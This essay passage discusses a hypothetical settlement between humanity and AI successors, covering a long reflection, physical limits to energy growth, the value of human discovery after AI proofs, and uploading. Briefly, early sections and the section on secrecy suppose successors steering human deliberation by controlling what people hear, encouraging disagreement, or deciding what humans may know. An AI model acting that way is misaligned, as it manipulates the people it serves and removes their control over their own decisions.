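Reflection uses little matter or energy. All the world's universities, parliaments and newspapers run on part of the energy humans use today, and that total is a negligible fraction of the starlight within reach. Keeping reflection independent of the successors would be harder. Humans would need teachers, archives, instruments and computers that the successors did not control, and enough people trained to notice a bad argument. Otherwise the successors could decide the outcome by choosing what people heard.

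People would also need room to try things. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives the example of a teenager who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and hates the work within a month of starting. Humanity could make the same mistake about living for a thousand years or leaving Earth. If a few communities tried these things first, humanity could discover the mistake while it affected few people. Members of those communities would have to be free to leave, and other communities would have to be free not to copy them.

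A ban on enhancement would make the long reflection harder. MacAskill thinks higher intelligence and greater empathy would be good on almost any moral view, so people might want both before they made the largest decisions. But enhanced people might judge very differently from those who had agreed to the reflection, and some would doubt that the conclusions were still their own. Keeping some unenhanced communities in the discussion would at least show where the two groups disagreed.

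Humans would also need some control over the timetable. The successors might become impatient after ten years, before the first children born during the reflection had grown up. But if humans could extend the reflection without limit, the successors might have to reserve resources for people who did not intend to decide. One possible compromise is a temporary commitment with fixed dates for review.

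Finally, the agreement would have to specify what happens if humans never reach a conclusion. Suppose the reserved galaxies go to the successors unless a large majority of humans agrees on how to use them. The successors would then have a reason to encourage disagreement among humans. If the galaxies went to humans by default, humans who wanted them would have little reason to take part in the reflection. Dividing the galaxies between the two sides after a deadline would give each something to lose from a failure to agree.

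## Must human growth stop anyway? Physical limits

Steady growth in energy use has to end, and sooner than most people expect, but people could become enormously richer before it does. This weakens one objection to open-ended development, which is that physics will stop human growth anyway, so a ceiling at today's level would only make it stop earlier.

### How long energy use could keep growing

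If energy use starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction a each year, the time it takes to reach a level P is:

t = ln(P / P₀) / ln(1 + a)

The sunlight reaching Earth is about 9,000 times present human energy use. For 2% growth, ln(1 + a) is 0.0198, and ln(9,000) is 9.1, so human energy use would reach that level in 9.1 / 0.0198, or about 460 years. The table also gives the times for the higher levels, calculated with the same formula.

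| Level | Years at 1% | Years at 2% | Years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 910 | 460 | 95 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,100 | 1,550 | 320 |
| A large galaxy | 5,500 | 2,750 | 570 |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | 7,700 | 3,870 | 800 |

The 2% column is close to the recent growth rate. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) finds that energy use grew by an average of 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy uses 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, he calculates, it would take just over 400 years for energy use to match the sunlight reaching the Earth and 1,300 years to match the Sun's total output. An error of a factor of ten in the starting figure would change the times in the 2% column by only 116 years.

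The last two rows are impossible. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, as Murphy points out, so in 2,750 years even a ship at the speed of light would cover less than 3% of that distance. People expanding in every direction at light speed can reach a volume of at most (4/3)π(ct)³ after t years, where c is the speed of light. Because this volume rises with the cube of time, its yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million.

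Space near the Sun holds roughly one star for every 250 cubic light years. Suppose humans set out at light speed on the day they began to use the Sun's whole output. Suppose also that every star they reached was as bright as the Sun, though most are much dimmer. The energy from those stars would support 2% growth for about 800 years, and after that it would be permanently too little. Even on these generous assumptions, 2% growth would end about 2,350 years from now.

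Slower growth could continue long after that. The Milky Way is a flat disc, so over long distances, territory inside it would grow with the square of time. People who had been expanding for 1,000 years could still enlarge their territory about a hundredfold over the next 9,000.

### Waste heat on Earth

Humans who stayed on Earth would reach a limit much earlier, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse effect of human emissions. Waste heat is negligible now, but it grows with energy use even without fossil fuels.

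In their model, waste heat of Q watts per square metre warms the Earth by:

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin, and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs, in watts per square metre. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels, because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from the roughly 30% of sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. The table's solar column assumes perfectly black panels that waste nothing, so real ones would do worse.

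| Energy use, compared with today | Warming from nuclear power or fuels | Warming from ideal solar panels | Years away at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.1 °C | 0.3 °C | 230 |
| 1,000 times | 11 °C | 3 °C | 350 |
| 5,000 times | 45 °C | 16 °C | 430 |

Balbi and Lingam suggest that rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that with warming of about 42 °C the planet could begin to lose its oceans to space. With nuclear power, humans would reach 6 °C of warming at about 550 times their present energy use, after about 320 years of 2% annual growth. Ideal solar panels would delay this by only 60 years.

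These estimates are rough because the model leaves out clouds, winds and any greenhouse warming along the way. Abbot and Malani checked Murphy's simpler calculation against the results of detailed climate models and found that growth at 2.3% would still make the Earth uninhabitable in about 300 years. They add that the problem would disappear if people moved power generation and industry into space.

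A settlement that confined humans to the Earth would rule that out but still leave them a lot of room. In a podcast interview about an economy run by AI, Wiblin and Shulman discuss an energy budget of a million watts for every person on Earth. Shulman calculates that this could run 50,000 AI minds per person if computers became as efficient as brains. This budget is about 420 times what people use now. By the formula above, using it all would warm the Earth by 1.4 °C if the energy came from ideal solar panels, or 4.6 °C if it came from nuclear power.

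### How little energy a thought could take

People could also get more from each unit of energy. For computation, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a lower limit in 1961. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so the minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, which is a common but very uncertain estimate, each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or about seven million times that minimum. Uploads might therefore think millions of times as much as people do now on the same energy. If efficiency improved by 2% a year, it would reach the limit in about 800 years.

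Because the minimum energy is proportional to temperature, a computer in deep space at 3 kelvin could run on a hundredth of the energy. On Earth, refrigerating the computer would use up the saving.

Engineers might also get around the limit by building reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman accept that such a machine could release as little heat as its designers liked if it ran slowly enough. But they object that any mind with a finite memory must eventually erase something to make room for new experiences.

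Computing speed also has a physical limit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second. If performance kept doubling every two years, computers would reach that limit within 250 years.

### Can value grow when energy use does not?

Economists often reply that growth means more value, which need not take more energy. Abbot and Malani relate the two with an identity between yearly growth rates:

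energy use = population + income per person − output per unit of energy

From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew by 2.07% a year. Population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while efficiency improved by 1.2%. If population and energy use stayed constant and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, income per person could still rise by 1.2% a year. People would be 3.3 times as rich after a century and about 150,000 times as rich after 1,000 years. By then, each unit of energy would have to produce about 150,000 times as much economic output as it does today.

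Murphy doubts that efficiency can keep improving for nearly that long. Electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

Murphy also uses prices to argue that economic growth must stop. If energy use levelled off when physical goods made up half of the economy, and the economy still grew tenfold every century, physical goods would be 5% of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food and energy would become almost free, which Murphy finds absurd, because one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Since everyone needs food, its price would stop falling relative to incomes, and growth in the rest of the economy would stop too.

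This argument is stronger as a claim about measured output than as one about how well people live. A government could stop anyone from cornering the food supply, and expensive bread would not prevent doctors from finding better treatments. Murphy accepts that innovation and improvements in quality could continue after the economy stopped growing, and Mill expected much the same of a stationary state.

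Abbot and Malani's fuller model puts the waste-heat limit anywhere from less than a century away to never, where "never" means at least a thousand years away. The date depends heavily on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model assumes that output keeps growing at its historical rate, so if innovation slows, the economy must use more energy to make up the difference. A real economy might instead grow more slowly, which would delay the limit.

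Over much longer periods, the case against endless growth is stronger. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, calculates that an economy that doubled every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Only about 10⁷⁰ atoms lie within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's reasoning in an Econlib post (2009), arguing that "Economics is about value, not matter." He suggested that everyone could preside over a simulated utopia, and that few people would care whether it was accurate down to the last microbe. Several readers replied that simulations run on physical computers, so once all the available computers were busy, people would have to choose between running more minds and giving existing minds better worlds. In *Limits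 to growth* (2009), Hanson answered that virtual experiences might be very enjoyable, but not enough to provide the enormous increases in value that endless growth requires.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term future, offers a more cautious version in *This Can't Go On*. He assumes growth of only 2% a year and finds that after 8,200 years there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. An economy that doubled every year would hit the same limit within about 250 years.

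In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky responds to readers who thought that quality of life could keep rising without more material. He asks them to imagine a second so wonderful that it is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and then a whole year of such seconds, enjoyed by as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy. At 2% growth a year, the economy would reach this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Anyone who expects growth to continue after that must believe that lives could become far better still.

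Karnofsky does not offer this as a proof. In an online discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one reader objected that we cannot locate the physical limit from intuitions about atoms. The reader also quoted a 2009 comment in which Ord grants that any region of space is conjectured to have only finitely many distinguishable states. If so, and if value depends only on those states, one of them must be the best, so value in that region cannot rise forever. But nobody knows how good the best state is. Hanson's later claim, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, covers only "human-like psychologies". Minds very different from ours might get much more value from the same matter.

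Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years is therefore very unlikely. But at that rate a thousandfold increase would take only 350 years, and a millionfold increase 700. Neither Hanson's argument nor Karnofsky's is a reason to think humans could not get that far.

### Could thought continue forever?

Life might continue forever even if growth ended. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a society with a finite store of energy to have an infinite number of thoughts. He assumed that a mind is defined by its structure, so it could move from flesh into some other material and run at any temperature. A mind at half the temperature would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. As the universe cooled, its inhabitants could cool too and make their energy last longer and longer.

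The maximum rate at which matter can radiate heat falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat a mind produces falls only with the square, so below some temperature the mind could not get rid of its own heat. Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate for an ever larger part of the time, continuing to shed heat while it slept.

Suppose the temperature falls as t⁻ᵖ and the society is awake for a fraction of the time that falls at the same rate. The total amount of thought and the total energy used are then proportional to:

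thought: ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt

energy: ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt

The first integral grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and the second stays finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any p that meets both conditions allows endless thought from finite energy. For p = 0.4, total thought grows as t to the power 0.2, so each doubling of the society's total thought would take 32 times as long as the one before.

Krauss and Starkman reply that the scheme fails if dark energy keeps the expansion of the universe accelerating at a constant rate. Space would then have a minimum temperature, about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and no mind could run below it without a refrigerator that used energy. They argue that hibernation would fail in other expanding universes as well, because the alarm clock needed to wake the sleepers uses energy and eventually breaks. A civilisation could also gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory would be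 finite and it would have to keep erasing information.

According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson acknowledged that his original plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but argued that it could still work if analogue machines replaced digital computers. Nobody knows whether dark energy will stay constant. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes many incompatible models of its future and finds that life eventually dies out in most of them. For now, the evidence favours Krauss and Starkman's conclusion that life cannot be eternal, though they think beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle last for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

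If Dyson's plan worked, only people free to leave their bodies and slow themselves down could follow it. A ban on enhancement in a static reserve would therefore shorten humanity's future even if the reserve had plenty of energy.

### What a distant limit means for a settlement

A ceiling set by all the starlight within reach would be about 33 orders of magnitude higher than one set at today's level. Even on Earth, energy use could grow by nearly three orders of magnitude before waste heat became the limit. A child will stop growing at about 18, but that is no reason to stop her growing at four. Likewise, a defender of the static reserve needs a reason other than physical limits to set the ceiling at today's level.

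In a finite universe, humans and the successors would eventually compete for resources if both kept growing, possibly long before humans reached any physical limit themselves. If both started at today's human energy use and the successors' use grew by 10% a year, the successors would need the Sun's whole output after 320 years. Humans, growing at 2% a year, would by then be using about 570 times as much energy as today, which is still less than a thirty-billionth of what the Sun produces. From then on, until new supplies arrived from other stars, every additional watt for humans would mean one less for the successors. The loss would be tiny at first, but defenders of open-ended development cannot say that it would always be zero. They can still oppose setting a ceiling in advance, but they need a rule for dividing resources when the two sides' claims conflict.

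Everyone will eventually live in something close to a stationary society, as people who admire such societies can point out. After a million years of expansion at light speed, territory could grow by at most 0.024% over an 80-year lifetime, which is too little for anyone to notice. Humanity and the successors would both face this slowdown and have to learn to live well without much growth. But people can do that at a thousand or a trillion times today's level as well as at today's, so the slowdown is not a reason to choose one level over another.

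Waste heat suggests a deadline for those who would rather decide later. It is much closer than the few thousand years that people often want to wait before discussing such limits, a reaction Karnofsky describes in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* At 2% growth, humans on Earth would have about 320 years before they needed to move industry into space or stop increasing their energy use. If AI raised growth to 10%, they would have about 66 years, and many people alive when the settlement was signed would still be alive to debate what came next.

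## Is discovery worth anything once an AI knows the answer?

Human science could end long before it reached any physical limit, because the AI successors might make all the discoveries first. Suppose a mathematician spends six years proving a conjecture that the successors proved before she was born. If her work is worthless, a right to scientific progress would mean little, and the successors could satisfy it by giving humans a complete archive of their discoveries.

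### Four goods in one discovery

A person who proves a new theorem gets at least four things. She knows it is true, understands why, is the first to prove it, and exercises a difficult skill. These used to come together in research, so mathematicians seldom had to ask which they wanted most. Once the AI successors have a proof, a mathematician can get some of these things without the others.

| What she does | Knowledge | Understanding | Being first | Exercise of skill |
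|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the successors for the result | Yes | Little | No | No |
| Studies their proof | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Proves it again without looking | Yes | Yes, often deeper | No | Yes |
| Proves something nobody has proved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. Anyone can now know that the hypothesis is true, but few people will learn why from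 the formal proof.

Being first is the only one of the four goods that humans lose just because the successors have the answer. It was always scarce, since only one person or team can be first to each discovery. Almost everyone who has understood Pythagoras's theorem did so long after somebody had proved it.

### What makes a discovery an achievement

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult for someone if it takes them a great deal of intense effort. They cause the product competently if they understand well enough how their actions bring it about, so lucky accidents don't count. The product can be worthless and the achievement still valuable, as when a climber reaches a summit and comes straight down again, because much of the value of an achievement lies in exercising the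 will and reason.

On this account, the mathematician's six years of work are a real achievement, because an archive she never opened did not make the work any easier. If she had typed the conjecture into an AI system and received a proof, the process would have been easy and she would have had little idea how the system produced it. Bradford's theory still allows the product to matter, so discovering a cure for a disease could be worth more than rediscovering it.

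Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas discussed achievement in a 2006 exchange, *Games and the Good*. On their account, as Shulman and Bostrom summarise it, achievements are more valuable the more they result from practical reason. The best ones meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. A long proof has this structure, with a theorem that rests on lemmas, which rest on smaller lemmas. Someone who later works out the whole proof for herself exercises as much practical reason as the first discoverer, and much more than someone who checks a published proof line by line. Hurka thought games were the clearest case of value that lies in the process, because their goals are trivial. Tasioulas gave more weight to the good of play.

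Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could have this good too. They imagine "super-achievers" that pursue increasingly elaborate projects and never lose motivation or concentration. If every goal in a plan splits into four smaller ones, the fifth level has 1,024 parts and the tenth has over a million, and a digital mind might keep track of them all. Bradford's theory is less favourable to such minds, because a proof that takes them no effort does not count as an achievement. But they could choose harder problems.

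Human science is therefore hard to defend as a way to increase the world's total achievement, because the successors would probably achieve more with the same resources. A better defence is that achievements are good for the people who accomplish them. If a mother has run forty marathons, her son still has to run one himself to experience finishing it.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept a rule against it because the rule makes golf possible. Proving a known theorem without looking up the proof is a game in this sense. Suits considered a nearly identical case, a utopia where computers already hold all the answers. Someone there who loves the search for truth can treat science like a crossword and refuse to look up the solution.

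But Suits imagined that some people would decide a life of games was hardly worth living, and would persuade themselves that long-solved scientific problems needed solving again. His definition of playing a game excludes anyone who has no choice. If the successors locked the archive against the mathematician's will, she would face an unnecessary obstacle without having agreed to play.

John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) gives more weight to what people would lose. Danaher argues that automation cuts the link between human effort and important results, such as explaining nature or curing disease. He compares a "cyborg utopia", where people enhance themselves to catch up with the machines, with a "virtual utopia", where they devote themselves to games and other pursuits with little at stake. Danaher prefers the virtual one. The mathematician could still prove theorems there, as other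 people play the violin, but she could no longer think that anyone was waiting for the answer.

Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Under what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with hobbies. Under deep redundancy, much of the effort in hobbies is unnecessary too, because technology can deliver the results directly. People would not need to exercise to be fit, or study to learn. The mathematician would still have to work through a proof to understand it under shallow redundancy, but under deep redundancy a device could give her that understanding overnight. Bostrom replies that people can adopt goals that include their own effort, such as proving a theorem unaided, which no machine can do for them.

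### Games after the machines won

Chess and Go are a test of whether people keep doing something after machines do it better. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The website Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and reported 200 million in 2025. These figures count accounts, many of them idle, and the pandemic and a popular television series also brought in players. Still, the growth is evidence against the idea that people lose interest once a machine is unbeatable.

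In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was compared with the moves the program would have chosen. Players made markedly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves were better than earlier novel moves had been.

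Go professionals improved partly by studying the machines' play, which counts against the idea that humans need protection from superior answers. But their improvement doesn't show that they were all happy to have those answers. Lee Sedol, for whom being first had been a large part of the point of playing, retired in 2019 and explained that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat.

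Draughts is closer to a theorem with a known proof. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but people still hold championships. However, all three games have an advantage over science, where a theorem stays proved. Every match poses a new problem, and organisers can forbid players to consult a machine while they solve it.

### What mathematicians think they are losing

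Mathematics is now going through something similar. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the subject's most famous problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that two days later a speaker at Berkeley warned an audience of about 150 students and academics that their profession might not survive, and that they reacted angrily. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not expect ever again to be "actually needed" to prove a theorem.

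In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that if AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, people will stop passing ideas to each other and the subject will decay.

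Their complaint is largely about understanding and training, both of which humans could keep even if they were no longer the first to make discoveries. Collas (2026), a French mathematician's essay, quotes William Thurston's remark from 1994: "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston's career supports the medallists' fear. In the 1970s he proved so many results about foliations, a way of slicing up geometric spaces, that other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because he was leaving so little to prove. Thurston later blamed this partly on having published results without conveying how he thought about them. In his next field he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and the field flourished. If successors behaved like the younger Thurston, they could leave humans little to discover in a subject without forbidding anyone to study it.

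Gowers, also a Fields medallist, refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum between solving problems to gain understanding and seeking understanding to solve problems, and that neither temperament is wrong. People who mainly want to solve open problems have more to lose from AI, and still being able to understand the solutions is little comfort to them.

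Gowers does agree that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, and gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began listing the differences between successive cubes:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

He found that the same process applied to nth powers always ends in a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is 6 for cubes). Mathematicians had long known this, and he got no closer to Fermat. But the rediscovery helped him understand the subject much better when his teachers later covered it.

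Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen notes that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. People might come to understand AI proofs collectively too. This is plausible as long as the proofs arrive slowly enough for people to keep up.

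### Who gets the credit

Priority, the credit for finding a result first, is already causing disputes. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the paper on Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May, names only "OpenAI" as its author. Most publishers refuse to list AI systems as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Quanta Magazine's November report, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, adds that Anthropic does name Claude as an author, while the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for humans. Even if such a rule keeps AI systems from being listed as authors, it doesn't make a human the first to find the proof.

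In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that reviewers judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains is indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem or creating a new concept. If successors could do all of that too, human credit would fall to zero. Bradford's theory gives nearly the opposite result, because it counts the effort a person actually made. The two can be compatible because Guo's rule measures what the world gained from having a human do the work, while Bradford's theory measures what the human gained.

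Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to care less about who finds a result first. They want universities to judge mathematicians less by papers alone and more by talks, discussions and oral examinations, where a person has to show understanding. This would give people a reason to master results that an AI had found first.

Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Thousands of people signed a letter of protest. After talks between the two sides, the organisers changed the task to finding new proofs of old results. One candidate is a theorem whose 1963 proof ran to more than 250 pages and filled an entire journal issue. Nobody doubts the theorem, but both sides agreed that a clearer proof would still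 advance mathematics.

### Why the decompilers gave up

Some communities do break up. Decompilation reconstructs a video game's source code from the finished program, and a medium-sized game used to take a team of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev listed these projects and tracked how much of each was complete. In October 2026 its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that the site was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that people with AI tools had been copying unfinished projects and completing them with little effort. Encounter wrote that watching the percentage rise had become "a hollow numbers game," though it had been fun when every fraction of a percent took real work.

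The volunteer decompilers were always rediscovering code that somebody at Nintendo or another studio had written decades earlier, and in some cases the studio still had it. For years that did not spoil the project. Then it became easy for anyone to get a rough version, and the community could no longer tell which projects people had mainly done themselves.

VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter thought careful use of AI could speed the work up considerably, and did not blame AI itself. Part of the complaint was that outsiders wanted playable copies, while the volunteers wanted to understand how the games worked. A chess federation can ban computers from a tournament and punish cheats, but the decompilers published their work for anyone to use and could not stop someone else from finishing it. If human scientists in a world of successors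 wanted recognition for working unaided, they would need rules like the federation's.

### If the successors kept answers secret on request

The simplest such rule would let people ask the successors not to tell them certain things. A supervisor who sets a student a problem often knows roughly how to solve it but keeps quiet so that the student will learn. The successors could do the same for adults, and give hints to anyone who got stuck.

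Such a request would let people use their skill and gain most of the understanding that comes from effort, but it would delay knowledge and could not make them the first to find the answer. People would differ on whether it felt worthwhile. The young Gowers did not know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and he might have been less excited if he had known. Some people enjoy a crossword even when the solution is on the next page, but others would not spend six years on a problem that had already been solved.

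Some mathematicians already choose to work without AI. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze told The Next Web that he thinks about his ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. But Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. By late November, Quanta's authorship report put it at about half. Mathematicians who compete for jobs may feel they have no choice but to use AI, so these figures are weak evidence of what they would do if their living did not depend on results.

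It is much harder for a whole field to stay ignorant than for one person. Suppose 1,000 researchers agree not to open the archive, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing an important answer, by accident or on purpose. The chance that nobody does so within ten years is:

0.9999^(1,000 × 10) = 37%

After 50 years it is less than 1%. A field could reduce the damage by letting members filter what they read, as people do to avoid film spoilers, but it could not count on permanent secrecy.

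Secrecy can also harm people who never asked for it. If a disease killed 1,000 people a day and the successors withheld a cure for a year so that human researchers could look for it, 365,000 people would die. The successors could instead give patients the drug at once and withhold the explanation only from the few researchers who wanted to work it out themselves. A right to remain ignorant should therefore belong to individuals and cover only what they themselves learn. If the successors decided for everyone what humans may know, they would be rationing science, even if they believed that solving puzzles was good for us.

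### If humans had a field to themselves

Besides keeping answers secret, the successors could agree not to work on some subject at all, such as number theory. Humans could then be the first to find an answer, which is impossible if the successors already know it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician András Juhász rejects the thinking behind reserving a field for human discovery. In his view, we should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. The aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whoever makes the discoveries. A reserved field would deny answers to everyone, including people who want them, and work in other fields would still produce results in it. Results about prime numbers affect cryptography, for instance, so AI successors designing a secure network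 might prove a theorem in number theory without setting out to.

Humans might also find this kind of priority disappointing. A child who wins a race because her father slowed down really did finish first. If she finds out why she won, she may still be proud of her running, but she is unlikely to boast of beating him. Similarly, mathematicians in a reserved field could be proud of a hard proof while knowing that the successors might have found it in an afternoon.

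Reserving a question for humans temporarily is easier to defend. The successors could leave it to humans for 30 years and then publish whatever they knew, or publish sooner if somebody needed the answer. People who wanted the knowledge would have to wait, but not forever, and people who wanted to be first would have a fair chance. Humans have a separate reason to reflect on their own values themselves, because a prediction of what they would choose does not commit them to it.

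### How much energy human science would need

Most of these arrangements would take very little from the successors. A million full-time mathematicians, each using today's average of 2,300 watts per person for all purposes, would together use 2.3 × 10⁹ watts, about 0.01% of present human energy use. Storing finished knowledge would take even less. At 50 characters a line, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof come to about 850 megabytes, which fits on a phone.

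Experiments use more energy, but a settlement that fixed only humanity's resources could still leave room for many of them. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses roughly 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year of full operation, an average of about 150 megawatts. A thousand laboratories of that size would use about 0.8% of the energy humans use today.

A few questions would remain out of reach. Physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to merge at around 10²⁸ electronvolts per particle. To reach that energy, a straight accelerator that gained 100 million volts per metre would have to be about 13,000 light years long. Even if humanity's share were a whole solar system, it would be far too small to hold one. If the successors built such a machine, or found a cleverer method, they could give human physicists the raw measurements and let them work out the theory. The physicists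 would depend on the successors for data, much as most astronomers today depend on telescopes that other people built and run.

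## Enhancement and uploading: who would count as human?

Human scientists who no longer want to be outperformed by AI could try to join their successors. If people could enhance their minds and eventually move them into computers, there might be no separate human group left to confine, and the dispute over humanity's share would end. But philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive the change, and many people might refuse it. Those who didn't change would still need a settlement on humanity's share, including a rule for who counts as human.

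### From a better memory to a new body

People could move from enhancement to uploading in small steps. They might begin with drugs or gene therapies that sharpen memory, then add implants that connect the brain to computers. Later, surgeons might gradually replace all their neurons with artificial ones, and their minds could then run on other hardware.

Engineers might instead scan a brain and build the whole copy at once. With current methods, they could do this only after the person had died. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that technicians first fix the brain chemically and then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

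Brain implants are at an early stage. Neuralink's N1, which lets paralysed people move a cursor, has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has roughly doubled every five years. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a whole human brain would take about 130 years, though the successors might find a faster way.

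### Would the same person come out?

The philosopher Eric Olson defends a biological account of identity, on which each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal stays alive. Someone with a memory implant is still the same animal. A program in a data centre isn't an animal, so on this account anyone who uploads dies and a new being inherits their memories. Gradual replacement is harder to judge. An animal can survive with an artificial heart, but it is unclear how much of its brain could be artificial too.

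On the psychological account, which goes back to John Locke, a person survives as long as their memories, intentions and character continue in an unbroken chain, so a faithful upload would continue the chain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that emulation can count as survival, and compare it to regaining consciousness after a coma.

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers gives one argument that a person would survive uploading and one that they would not. For the second, suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed and engineers run his upload, DigiDave, in the next room. Dave is still sitting in his chair, so DigiDave must be someone else. If so, it is hard to see how killing Dave during the scan would have made DigiDave the same person as Dave.

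Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. If he survives every operation as the same person, he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and considers it the safest kind. He also thinks Dave would stay conscious, because otherwise Dave's experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish while he went on describing it exactly as before.

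A critic can reply that many harmless steps may add up to a harmful change, just as removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Also, if replacing 1% of the brain a month is safe, it is hard to say why 1% a minute would not be, even though that would replace the whole brain in under two hours.

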